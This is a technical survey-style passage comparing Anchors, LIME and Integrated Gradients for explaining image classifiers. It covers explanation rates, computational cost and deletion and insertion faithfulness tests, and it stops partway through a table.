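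The best-known comparison of Anchors and LIME is in the 2018 Anchors paper. Ribeiro and colleagues explained every case in a validation set, then simulated a user who applied each explanation to a separate test set. They trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted decision trees and a small neural network on each of three tabular datasets, which covered census incomes, reoffending by released prisoners and Lending Club loans.

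An anchor is a rule that applies only to cases that satisfy its conditions, so the simulated user made predictions only for those test cases. Coverage is the share of test cases for which the user made a prediction, and precision is the share of those predictions that matched the model's output. LIME's weights don't show which cases they apply to, so the experiment simulated two kinds of LIME user: a naive user, who applied the linear model to every test case, and a tuned user, who applied it only when it gave a probability above a threshold.

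| Data | Model | Precision: Anchors | Precision: naive LIME | Coverage: Anchors | Coverage: tuned LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Logistic | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Income | Trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Income | Neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Reoffending | Logistic | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Reoffending | Trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
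| Reoffending | Neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans | Logistic | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Loans | Trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans | Neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Anchors was far more precise than naive LIME in all nine pairs. But the naive LIME user made a prediction for every case, while the Anchors user made none for at least 71% of them, so the two precision columns are based on very different numbers of predictions.

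The comparison is fairer with the tuned user. For each pair of dataset and model, Ribeiro and colleagues chose the threshold that gave LIME the same average precision on the test set as Anchors. LIME then covered more cases in five pairs and Anchors in four. The thresholds ranged from 67% to 91% and often differed widely between models trained on the same data. Ribeiro and colleagues call this tuning cheating, because it required the model's outputs on the test set, which a real user wouldn't have. The results suggest that LIME's weights apply to other cases about as well as Anchors' rules do, but that users can't tell when to rely on them.

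LIME did much worse in an earlier version of the experiment, in *Nothing Else Matters*. The simulated user applied LIME's weights to every case within a certain distance of the original, and the forerunner of Anchors had higher precision at any given level of coverage. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a distance threshold did strictly worse than a probability threshold, so part of the earlier gap probably came from using distance to decide where LIME's weights applied.

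Every case in the validation set received a rule, so the coverage column doesn't measure how often the method produced an explanation. Several rules together also cover many more cases than one. For the tree model that predicts reoffending, ten anchors chosen to complement one another covered about half of the test cases, while a single anchor covered 4.8% on average.

We can't learn anything about image classifiers from these figures either, because an image anchor can't be applied to a test set of other photographs. The experiment left out Integrated Gradients and didn't count empty rules or rules that fixed nearly every feature.

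### Degenerate explanations in security software

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues came closer to measuring an explanation rate in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019). They call an explanation method complete if it can produce a non-degenerate explanation for every possible input. (This is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients, which concerns the sum of the attributions.) Their example of a degenerate explanation is a SHAP output that assigns zero to every feature of a harmless Android app. Randomly removing features from a harmless app rarely changes the classifier's prediction to malicious, so the regression had no variation in the predictions to fit.

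To estimate how common degenerate explanations are, researchers made randomly altered copies of inputs to four neural networks and checked how often the label changed. They had found that a method can sometimes produce a non-degenerate explanation when 5% of the copies change label, so they counted the inputs for which fewer than 5% did.

| System | Input | Harmless inputs that reach 5% | Harmful inputs that reach 5% | All inputs that fall short |
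|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Features of Android apps | 24.2% | 97.1% | 66.3% |
| DAMD | Bytecode of Android apps | 5.9% | 94.8% | 44.9% |
| Mimicus+ | Features of PDF files | 73.5% | 98.9% | 14.2% |
| VulDeePecker | Source code | 90.5% | 99.8% | 7.1% |

The average shortfall is 33% in this table but 29% in the accompanying text. In all four systems, most of the inputs that fall short are harmless ones. "Harmless" is a default label, like "no shape" for the shape detector, because it is hard to overturn by removing evidence.

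These figures also roughly indicate how often Anchors would return an empty rule, although Warnecke and colleagues didn't test Anchors. If fewer than 5% of an input's altered copies change label, the empty rule has a precision above 0.95, the usual threshold. A search that uses the same copies and tests the empty rule first would therefore return it for many of the inputs that fall short. The inputs that fall short make up about two thirds of all inputs for Drebin+, but only 7% for VulDeePecker.

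The 5% test is too strict for LIME because LIME can fit the score of a class, which may vary a good deal from copy to copy even if the label never changes. It is also too lenient because it counts only the copies that change label. The detector that needs all eight regions passes easily, although so few copies keep its label that LIME has little information to fit. A better test would require at least 5% of the copies to keep the label and at least 5% to change it.

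Warnecke and colleagues treat Integrated Gradients as complete because it computes its values directly from the network, which seems generous. If the baseline is a vector of zeros, it represents an app with no features. If the network labels this empty app harmless, a harmless app may have nearly the same score as the baseline. The attributions then add up to almost zero, and the map fails the second condition of the test proposed above.

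They also measured how far the top features agreed between runs. Integrated Gradients scored a perfect 1.0 on every system because it uses no random sampling. LIME scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on three of the systems and 0.04 on DAMD, whose inputs have up to 520,000 features. With only 500 altered copies per explanation, LIME was unlikely to pick the same top features from so many in each run. A photograph with 60 superpixels is much easier, and the ten-run test in *Inpainting Insights* found far better agreement on photographs.

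### What researchers have measured on images

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) give the most direct figures for image anchors in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. They trained networks to output a sufficient set of pixels along with each label, and used Anchors on ordinary networks as one of the comparisons. They counted any search longer than ten minutes as a timeout.

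| Images | Network | Timeouts | Average share of the image in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Simple feed-forward network | 0% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-18 | 0% | 20.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ResNet-50 | 1.09% | 20.3% |

Anchors therefore returned a rule in time for about 99% of the ImageNet photographs, which supports the claim that the bare rate is close to 100%. The averages are much less informative about the explanation rate. If every rule covered a fifth of its image, the average would be 20% and all the rules would pass the size test. The average would also be 20% if four in five rules were empty and the rest covered the whole image, but then none would pass. The actual explanation rate is surely between these extremes, but it can't be determined from the published average.

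*MAnchors* reports a larger experiment on 2,000 ImageNet photographs from ten categories, with YOLOv8 as the classifier. Its appendix charts the average coverage and length of the rules but doesn't give the share that were empty or included every superpixel. The two averages together can at least reveal an extreme mixture of empty and whole-image rules. If every rule has two superpixels out of ten, and a fair coin toss decides whether each superpixel is kept, the average coverage is 0.25. A mixture of empty and whole-image rules with the same average length has an average coverage of 0.80. The experiment also used an accepted risk δ of 0.6, compared with 0.05 in the 2018 paper, so more of its rules may fall short of the precision threshold.

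A rule of reasonable size can still fail when the image is altered in a different way. Bassan and colleagues tested the same MNIST anchors in three ways. When they searched for the most damaging small changes to the pixels outside the rule, 97.5% of the anchors preserved the label. When they gave those pixels random values, 91.1% did. When they painted them black, only 16.1% did, not much more than the roughly 10% expected by chance with ten digits. A study that counted only rules that hold up could therefore report an explanation rate anywhere from 16.1% to 97.5% for these anchors, depending on how it filled the rest of the image.

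More realistic copies can also expose weak rules. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) reports a test of Anchors on 50 MNIST images, using a set of decision trees that told 3s from 5s. Anchors searched for rules with a precision of 0.95. When the researchers filled in the pixels outside each rule using a statistical model of real digits, average precision fell to 0.66, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Rules of the same size from their own method, which used that statistical model in its search, reached 0.86. On census data, the anchors kept a precision of 0.98 under the same kind of check, so good results on tables don't guarantee good results on images.

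Timeouts are much more common when the input has many features, because each round of the search has more candidates to compare. Bassan and colleagues found that 20% of searches on film reviews ran out of time. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) applied the same ten-minute limit to networks that predict the next step in a business process, using 200 cases from each of four datasets. Anchors returned a rule for 100% and 95% of predictions on the two datasets with short cases, but for only 26% and 4% on the two where cases could have up to 74 and 123 events. Between 9% and 52% of the returned rules preserved the prediction when the other features took random values. Dividing an image into superpixels largely avoids timeouts, but building image anchors from single pixels would make them common again.

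Both Anchors and LIME do badly by stricter standards. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) used formal logic to check explanations of models other than image classifiers. An explanation failed if its features didn't guarantee the prediction or if some of them were unnecessary. Most explanations from either method failed, and neither method was clearly better. Anchors isn't designed to guarantee the prediction, since its usual target is 95%. LIME had an advantage because the experimenters gave it the number of features a correct explanation needed.

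There is even less evidence on how often LIME and Integrated Gradients give usable explanations for images. Chaves's 12 clear LIME failures don't establish a failure rate. Telnoff and colleagues found an average R² of 0.39 with quickshift, which is above the 0.2 cutoff, but an average doesn't show how many documents fell below it. No one seems to have published counts of how many photographs produce a blank Integrated Gradients map or fail the completeness check.

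### An experiment that would compare them

No study appears to have run all three methods on the same images and counted the informative outputs. A simple experiment could do this with one network and 1,000 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet, using the same superpixels and replacement colours for Anchors and LIME. With 1,000 images, the margin of error for each method's rate of informative outputs would be at most about three percentage points.

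The settings need to be fixed in advance, because adjusting them image by image would inflate the rate of usable explanations. Seldon describes the precision threshold, the share of superpixels to mask and the tolerance as key to getting a sensible image anchor. Anchors and LIME should run ten times per image with different random seeds. Integrated Gradients needs only one run per baseline, but it should use at least a black, a white and a noise baseline, since passing with one doesn't guarantee passing with another.

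The results should list each type of failure separately. For Anchors, these are a timeout, an empty rule, a rule over the size limit and a rule below the precision threshold. Empty rules should have their own column because an empty rule still shows that the label stays the same under nearly all masking. Breaking the results down by the network's confidence would also help, since long rules are more likely near the decision boundary and empty ones far from it. A single overall rate would depend heavily on how many easy photographs the sample contained.

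The tests for a usable explanation also need checking. One check is to apply them to explanations of a fake classifier that gives each distinct image a random label. Anchors should then need nearly the whole image, LIME's R² should stay at noise level, and Integrated Gradients should return a blank map because the classifier's output has zero gradient. If the test for one method passes more than a few of these explanations, it is too lenient, and that method's rate isn't comparable with the others. A second check would use networks trained to rely on a known mark in the image, and count how many of the explanations that pass omit the mark.

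## What does each method cost to run?

Most of the computing time usually goes into running the classifier. For example, fitting LIME's linear model to 1,000 copies of an image with 60 superpixels takes a few million multiplications, while a single pass through Inception-V3 takes about five billion. The simplest way to compare the three methods is therefore to count how often each one runs the classifier.

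LIME runs the classifier once per copy, or 1,000 forward passes by default in the version that Garreau and Mardaoui studied. Integrated Gradients typically needs 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. Each takes a forward pass to compute the score and a backward pass to compute the score's slope for every input value. A single backward pass covers all 268,203 input values of Inception-V3, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

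Anchors doesn't use a fixed number of perturbed copies of the image. With Alibi's defaults, it can stop after 100 copies if the empty rule qualifies as an anchor, but a difficult image may need tens of thousands.

### Why some images take Anchors so long

*MAnchors* gives the average running time of Anchors as

O(k · n log n · log(n/τ) · T).

The O means that the time grows in proportion to this expression, up to an unknown constant. The terms are:

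- **T**, the time for one run of the classifier.
- **k**, the number of superpixels in the final rule, which is also the number of rounds in the search.
- **n**, the number of superpixels in the image, which is also the number of candidates in the first round.
- **log n** and **log(n/τ)**, which allow for luck. With more candidates, a poor one is more likely to look good by chance, so the search needs more copies of each.

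By this formula, each round takes about 19 times as much computation with 60 superpixels as with 10, and about 650 times as much with the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, where every pixel was a separate feature, Anchors took an average of 454 seconds per digit.

The formula oddly uses the precision threshold τ where the usual analysis of KL-LUCB uses the accepted risk δ. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 slightly lowers log(n/τ), but in practice a higher threshold tends to mean longer rules and more computation.

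A more serious omission is that the formula has no term for how close the candidates are. Suppose two candidates both have precision q. After N copies each, their bounds lie about √(2βq(1 − q)/N) from the estimates, where β is the caution constant from the Anchors section. The search can stop comparing them once both margins together fit within the tolerance ε, which takes about

N ≈ 8βq(1 − q)/ε²

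copies of each. The constant β grows slowly during the search, and the next table sets it to 16.

| Tolerance ε | Copies per tied candidate, precision 1/4 | Copies per tied candidate, precision 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (2018 paper) | 2,400 | 3,200 |
| 0.15 (Alibi default) | 1,070 | 1,420 |
| 0.25 (Alibi's cat example) | 380 | 510 |

With Alibi's default tolerance, the shape detector with three shape regions out of ten therefore needs around 8,000 copies. About three quarters of them are used to compare shape regions that are exactly equal, where either choice would be correct. The detector with eight shape regions out of 20 needs around 30,000 copies because it requires more rounds, with more candidates in each.

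Images near the decision boundary also take a lot of computation, because their rules tend to be long and many candidate rules keep the label about half the time, where q(1 − q) is largest.

Confirming the final rule can also be slow if its precision is close to the threshold. The 2018 paper requires the lower bound on precision to exceed 0.95. With an accepted risk of 5%, confirming a rule under that requirement takes about 2,700 copies if its true precision is 0.96 and about 280,000 if it is 0.951. Alibi loosens the requirement and, in a typical run, accepts the 0.951 rule after roughly 130 copies, which is a good practical reason for the change.

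*Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) gives a simpler formula for Anchors, O(B · S), where B is the beam size and S is the number of samples per candidate. The formula leaves out the number of candidates and rounds, so we can't use it to explain why Anchors takes so much longer with 784 pixels than with ten superpixels.

Guaranteeing the shortest rule would be impractical even with more computing power. Bassan and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient set of features is NP-complete for common neural networks, even when the replacement for the other features is fixed. The worst-case running time of every known algorithm for such problems grows faster than any polynomial in the number of features. With random replacements, as in Anchors, the problem is believed to be harder still. Even getting reasonably close to the smallest size is intractable in general.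 Anchors is practical to run because it accepts a rule that passes the precision test, even if that rule is longer than necessary.

### A comparison with assumed times

The next table is based on three assumptions: one forward pass takes 5 milliseconds, a gradient evaluation takes three times as long, and the classifier handles one image at a time. It excludes the time needed for segmentation and for building the altered copies.

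| Run | Classifier runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 20 steps | 20 gradients | 0.3 s |
| Integrated Gradients, 128 steps | 128 gradients | 1.9 s |
| Integrated Gradients, 300 steps | 300 gradients | 4.5 s |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 noise baselines with 50 steps each | 800 gradients | 12 s |
| LIME, default | 1,000 passes | 5 s |
| LIME, ten runs | 10,000 passes | 50 s |
| Anchors, empty rule | 100 passes | 0.5 s |
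| Anchors, detector with 3 shape regions | about 8,000 passes | 40 s |
| Anchors, detector with 8 shape regions | about 30,000 passes | 150 s |

Integrated Gradients takes much less compute than LIME when run with 20 steps, but about as much with 300. Averaging it over 16 noise baselines, which worked best in Kavak and Wachinger's tests, takes more compute than a default LIME run. Garreau and Mardaoui compared 1,000 LIME queries with 20 gradient steps and concluded that the gradient steps are much faster, but they assumed that computing a gradient takes no longer than a forward pass, which favours Integrated Gradients.

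LIME takes little time on difficult images partly because it stops after 1,000 copies, even if the weights aren't meaningful. For the detector with eight shape regions, about 39 of 10,000 random copies would show the whole shape, which is enough to get the ranking right. Running 10,000 copies would take 50 seconds in this example, still a third of the time Anchors takes.

Anchors searches are fastest when they return an empty rule. A low average time may therefore mean only that many of the rules were empty, so anyone who reports an average should also give the number of empty rules.

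Users with access to a model's gradients can approximate LIME with less computation. Garreau and Mardaoui ran Integrated Gradients with 20 steps, using LIME's replacement image as the baseline, and added up the values in each superpixel. They compared the five highest-ranked superpixels with LIME's top five on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average Jaccard index was 0.35 for Inception-V3 and 0.43 for the smaller MobileNetV2, which means the two methods shared roughly three of the five. Random choices would score about 0.05, so the approximation is much better than chance, but it isn't a replacement for LIME.

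### What batching and superpixels change

A graphics processor (GPU) can process many images together in much less time than it would take to process them one by one. LIME and Integrated Gradients suit this well because all their inputs are set before the first run. Integrated Gradients needs more memory per image because the backward pass uses intermediate values from the forward pass, which limits its batch size.

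Anchors benefits less from batching because KL-LUCB needs the results of one batch to select which candidates to sample next, so the search is a long series of small batches. Alibi draws 100 copies at a time by default. A larger batch would use the GPU better but would waste copies on candidates that the search could already have dropped.

Segmentation adds a fixed amount of time per image for Anchors and LIME, and none for Integrated Gradients. It usually runs on the CPU, so a faster GPU doesn't speed it up. A modern GPU can finish LIME's 1,000 passes quickly, so segmentation takes up a larger share of the total time for LIME than for a long Anchors search.

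Adding superpixels makes Anchors slower but barely changes LIME's running time, because LIME uses a fixed number of copies. But keeping LIME's weights as reliable probably requires more copies, which would make LIME slower too.

### How many steps does Integrated Gradients need?

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the score difference. For a translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear, they used 100 to 1,000 steps. Checking the sum takes only two more forward passes, one for the image and one for the baseline, so it is sensible to start with 20 steps and double the number until the sum is close enough.

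Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, checked the individual attributions instead of their sum. They computed maps for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with step counts doubling from 1 to 256, and measured the average absolute difference from 300-step maps. They judged 128 steps sufficient and used that number in their experiments. This test is stricter than completeness because errors in different pixels can't cancel out. But the 300-step maps may also contain errors, and AlexNet has only eight layers, so 128 steps is a reasonable starting point for a modern network but may not be enough.

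Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each step takes no extra computation, so it is worth trying before adding steps. For the smooth detector with eight shape regions, getting the sum within 5% takes seven steps with midpoint gradients and just over 80 with gradients from the end of each step.

For some networks, Integrated Gradients can be computed with a single gradient. Hesse and colleagues removed the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output, from networks whose other parts all scale with their input. Multiplying every pixel value by α then multiplies the class's logit by α. The gradient is therefore the same all along the path from an all-zero baseline to the image, so each attribution is the pixel's value times the gradient at the image.

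The one-gradient shortcut requires networks trained without bias terms from the start, which lowers accuracy slightly. The share of ImageNet photographs with the correct label among the top five predictions fell from 79.2% to 78.5% for AlexNet, from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG16 and from 92.6% to 91.1% for ResNet-50. The shortcut isn't safe to use on the ordinary versions of these networks, where its results differed from Integrated Gradients by 79% to 98% on average. It also fixes the baseline at zero and applies to logits but not to probabilities.

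The smooth shape detector has a similar shortcut. Dimming all regions to a fraction α multiplies its score by αᵖ, and Hesse and colleagues proved that for such functions, each input's attribution is its value times its gradient, divided by p. In the fully lit image, each shape region has a brightness of 1 and a gradient of 1, so its attribution is 1/p and no integration is needed.

### Starting from an earlier rule

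*MAnchors* reuses rules from earlier images. Whenever it runs the full search on an image, it saves an intermediate rule that has reached a precision of 0.8. For each new image, it finds the most similar earlier one. If the two are similar enough, it replaces each superpixel in the saved rule with the most similar superpixel in the new image, such as one cat's ears with another's. It then adds superpixels one at a time until the rule reaches a precision of 0.95. If no earlier image is similar enough, it runs the full search.

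In the YOLOv8 experiment on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, run on a server with four GPUs, ordinary Anchors took an average of 61.3 seconds per image. The version with reuse took 31.9 seconds and used 47% fewer altered copies. On a text task with the language model Llama 2, reuse made the search 8.7 times as fast.

They suggest two reasons for the smaller gain on images and other tasks. One is that sampling takes up less of the total time when the model is fast. Their figures don't support this for images, where the total time fell by 48%, almost exactly as much as the number of copies did. If other work took up much of the time, the total would have fallen by less than the number of copies.

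Their other explanation fits better. The software has to run the full search on early images before it has rules to reuse, and this start-up phase can take up to 100 images per class. Each class had only 200 images, so a longer run would probably show a larger gain. Reuse helps little when someone wants to explain only a handful of unrelated photographs.

The drawback is that the rules get longer. The researchers chose settings that kept the average change in coverage below 10% and the average change in length below 25%. In the Llama 2 experiment, the average rule grew from 4.34 to 5.39 words and average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. If each word has an even chance of staying, adding one word to every rule would have halved the coverage. So most of the extra words probably went to rules that were already long, which contribute little to average coverage.

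Longer rules are to be expected, because an irrelevant superpixel carried over from a saved rule stays in the final rule, as a wrong choice does in the ordinary search. The researchers blame earlier images that weren't similar enough and suggest requiring a closer match. That would slow the search, because saved rules would be reused less often.

### Measured times

The running times in the original LIME paper are out of date. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around 10 minutes to explain one Inception prediction. The network was the slow part, since they explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples. In 2026, *Inpainting Insights* reported 4.4 seconds for LIME with its default settings and Inception-V3, on an NVIDIA L40 GPU.

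| Method | Seconds per image | Classifier | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.4 | Inception-V3 | NVIDIA L40 | *Inpainting Insights* |
| LIME-G (older inpainting variant) | 8.7–9.2 | Inception-V3 | NVIDIA L40 | *Inpainting Insights* |
| LILI (newer inpainting variant) | 12.1–12.6 | Inception-V3 | NVIDIA L40 | *Inpainting Insights* |
| Anchors | 61.3 | YOLOv8 | Server with four GPUs | *MAnchors* |
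| Anchors with reuse | 31.9 | YOLOv8 | Server with four GPUs | *MAnchors* |

LIME's running time hardly varied between images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds over 100 photographs. Searches for a sufficient set of regions vary far more. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) timed a beam search for such sets, related to the one in Anchors, on 100 ImageNet photographs with an NVIDIA V100 GPU. Increasing the beam size from 3 to 15 raised the average time from 11.3 to 27.8 seconds and the standard deviation from 7 to 25 seconds.

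The best recent figures for Integrated Gradients come from *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), which timed nine explanation methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU. The nine didn't include LIME or Anchors, but they did include RISE, which, like them, runs the classifier on many masked copies of an image.

| Classifier | One plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | RISE |
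|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.007 s | 0.046 s | 9.2 s |
| ConvNeXt | 0.009 s | 0.081 s | 14.2 s |
| VGG16 | 0.006 s | 0.115 s | 16.6 s |
| ViT | 0.009 s | 0.124 s | 11.3 s |

Integrated Gradients took 7 to 19 times as long as computing a single gradient. Running the usual 20 or more steps one after another should take at least 20 times as long, so batching probably explains the difference. Integrated Gradients was about 90 to 200 times as fast as RISE on the same images, classifiers and GPU, so the speed comparison is fair.

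Times can be fairly compared within *Inpainting Insights* and within *MAnchors*, but the 61.3 seconds for Anchors can't be fairly compared with the 4.4 seconds for LIME, because the classifiers, the hardware and probably the number of superpixels differed. Even the times for LIME alone vary widely. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) reports 28.6 seconds per satellite or aerial image, more than six times the figure for ImageNet photographs. According to the same study, the time depends mostly on the number of altered copies, which the user chooses.

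Published times range from about a tenth of a second for Integrated Gradients to several seconds for LIME and about a minute for Anchors. Differences in hardware alone are unlikely to explain gaps that large, and the methods rank in the same order by number of classifier runs at typical settings.

Training a second network to produce explanations may take less time overall than any of the three methods when there are a very large number of images to explain. Møller and colleagues did this with Ra-NEM, which took 0.002 to 0.005 seconds per image. Training took 700 seconds for ResNet-50 and up to 980 for the other classifiers. The time saved over Integrated Gradients would make up for the training time after roughly 8,000 to 16,000 images, depending on the classifier, but the second network needs retraining whenever the classifier changes.

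## How is the faithfulness of an attribution map measured?

Most tests of an attribution map alter the pixels it ranks highest and measure how the classifier's score changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised two such tests, deletion and insertion, when they introduced RISE in 2018. Most comparisons of attribution methods still use them.

Deletion starts from the photograph and replaces its pixels one after another, highest attribution first. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. Insertion starts from a reference image, such as a black or blurred one, and restores the photograph's pixels in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write both as averages over all N steps:

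deletion = (1/N) · Σₖ f(photograph with its top k pixels replaced)

insertion = (1/N) · Σₖ f(reference image with the top k pixels restored)

Here f is the probability of the explained class, and k runs from 1 to N. Each average is the area under the curve of f against the share of pixels changed. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so a map whose values were all ten times too large would get the same scores.

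### Both areas on four regions

Suppose an image has four regions, the shape detector needs both regions 1 and 2, and we replace a region by painting it black. If a map ranks the regions 1, 2, 3, 4, blacking out region 1 switches the detector off for every deletion step, so deletion is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0. For insertion, region 1 alone scores 0 and every later step scores 1, which gives (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. The table also covers a second detector, for which either region 1 or region 2 is enough.

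| Order of the regions | Needs both: deletion | Needs both: insertion | Needs either: deletion | Needs either: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (correct) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 (half right) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Random, on average | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 (backwards) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

When the detector needs both regions, deletion gives the correct map and the half-right one the same score, because removing region 1 causes the entire drop in the detector's output. When it needs either region, insertion has the same problem. Researchers therefore often report insertion minus deletion, which is 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and −0.25 for the four rows, whichever detector is used.

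The separate areas are hard to interpret without a random map for comparison. On the second detector, a random map has an insertion score of 0.83, higher than any map can reach on the first.

For insertion minus deletion, the random score needs no experiment. The pixels that a random order restores first are no different on average from those it leaves until last, so nearly all the terms cancel. What remains is

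(f(photograph) − f(reference image)) / N.

With thousands of pixels this is practically zero, provided both curves use the same replacement. A blank map's score is less predictable, because all its pixels tie. Software that breaks ties by position would remove the pixels row by row, so the score would depend on where the object is in the image.

Metric names are also inconsistent. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) computes its "deletion score" by removing the lowest-ranked pixels first, which is insertion run backwards, so a higher score is better.

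### Masked images are unlike the training data

A score can fall because masking removed evidence or because the masked image is unlike the training images. Suppose the "beagle" score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when black covers the top-ranked fifth of a photograph. The deletion curve doesn't show whether the score fell because the black hid the dog's muzzle or because hard black edges lower the score wherever they appear.

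Maps whose highest values fall on scattered single pixels are probably the most affected. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) tested a range of methods on 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network. The table includes Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse heat map from a network's last convolutional layers.

| Method | VGG16: deletion | VGG16: insertion | ResNet-50: deletion | ResNet-50: insertion |
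|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.065 | 0.154 |
| Plain gradient | 0.076 | 0.210 | 0.125 | 0.257 |
| RISE | 0.103 | 0.431 | 0.125 | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.453 | 0.139 | 0.563 |

On both networks, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score of all the methods and the worst insertion score. A likely reason is that replacing its top pixels scatters specks over the photograph, which can ruin a prediction wherever they fall. Restoring the same pixels puts only specks on an empty background, in which the network recognises nothing. The insertion score minus the deletion score is 0.059 for VGG16 and 0.089 for ResNet-50, not far above the zero expected of a random map. A low deletion score on its own is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful.

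Vision transformers can avoid part of the problem because they process an image as a set of patches, and software can hide a patch from the network without painting over it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, recommends hiding patches this way for transformers but notes that the method isn't yet common in medical imaging.

### The replacement can decide which method wins

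Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They ran more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the deletion test with different replacements. The study's 11 replacements included zeros, a random colour, two kinds of noise, the average colour of the dataset or of the image, and shuffled pixels. The deletion rankings changed so much that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing the replacement. Insertion rankings, which they compared on 14,000 explanations, were much more stable. On a vision transformer, deletion was just as unreliable and insertion was somewhat less stable than on ResNet-50.

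Picard and colleagues show that the instability occurs even in a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Replacing a pixel of value x and weight w with the value r lowers the score by w(x − r), and the best deletion order starts with the pixel that gives the largest drop. Suppose pixel A has weight 1 and value 0.9, and pixel B has weight 3 and value 0.4. With black (r = 0), the drops are 0.9 and 1.2, so B should go first. With mid-grey (r = 0.5), replacing A lowers the score by 0.4 while replacing B raises it by 0.3, so A should go first.

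For linear classifiers, LIME gives the same w(x − r) when r is its replacement colour (see the LIME section), and Integrated Gradients does when r is its baseline. Each method is therefore optimal when the test uses the same replacement as the method. A comparison between Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and LIME with average colours may mostly show which of the two replacements is closer to the one used in the test.

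Picard and colleagues also prove a result for a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. The change in score then depends only on the pixel's weight, and they conclude that the plain gradient gives the best order. The sign is wrong. Adding a positive amount to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, so the reverse order gives the lowest deletion area. Their main point still holds, because the best order for noise differs from the best order for black.

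### A proposed remedy for the replacement problem

To find out why insertion looks stable, Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each partly masked image was to the network, using the distance between the network's internal representation of that image and that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion area came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion area came from images close to it. They argue that insertion favours whichever map makes the image familiar to the network soonest, almost regardless of the replacement. The 80% figure shows where the area builds up, which may not be where the methods differ, but it is a good reason not to treat stable rankings as a sign of accuracy.

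The replacement for deleted pixels should remove information and keep the image familiar to the network. None of the existing replacements did both, and those that removed more information produced stranger images. Some were not neutral either, because the network confidently assigned a class to an image made entirely of the replacement.

Deletion scores can still be misleading when a generative model fills the gaps. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. With a correct map, deletion removes the snow first, but the generator replaces it with new snow. The network's score for "husky" stays high, so the map looks wrong. In another example, the generator produced nearly the same picture for a random selection of pixels as for a structured one, so the two maps would get similar deletion scores.

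The proposed remedy is to generate a separate replacement image for each network. An optimiser adjusts an image until the inputs to the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that only the layer's constant terms determine the class scores. To keep the image's texture natural, the optimiser fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset average and changes only the phases. The resulting images balanced removing information with staying familiar to the network better than the other replacements did.

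It is less clear whether this makes rankings of attribution methods more accurate. A replacement image that is uninformative to the network when shown whole may still affect the prediction when a piece of it is inserted into a photograph of a dog. Each network also has its own replacement image, which makes scores harder to compare between networks. Without a known correct ranking, a better balance between these two properties is only indirect evidence that the rankings are more accurate.

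ROAD, a deletion test that *What Pixels Are Enough?* includes among its measures, is an option that needs less computation. It replaces each removed pixel with roughly the weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise (noisy linear imputation). This should remove much of the advantage that scattered maps have in ordinary deletion, because filling in an isolated pixel from its neighbours nearly restores it. Large removed areas become smooth, so the test has less power when the evidence is also smooth.

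### Recent scores for Integrated Gradients and LIME

Published scores for Integrated Gradients vary enormously. The next table gives insertion minus deletion from four recent studies.

| Study | Network | Replacement in the test | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavak and Wachinger | ResNet-50 and PVT-v2, average over three datasets | Average colour | 0.013 |
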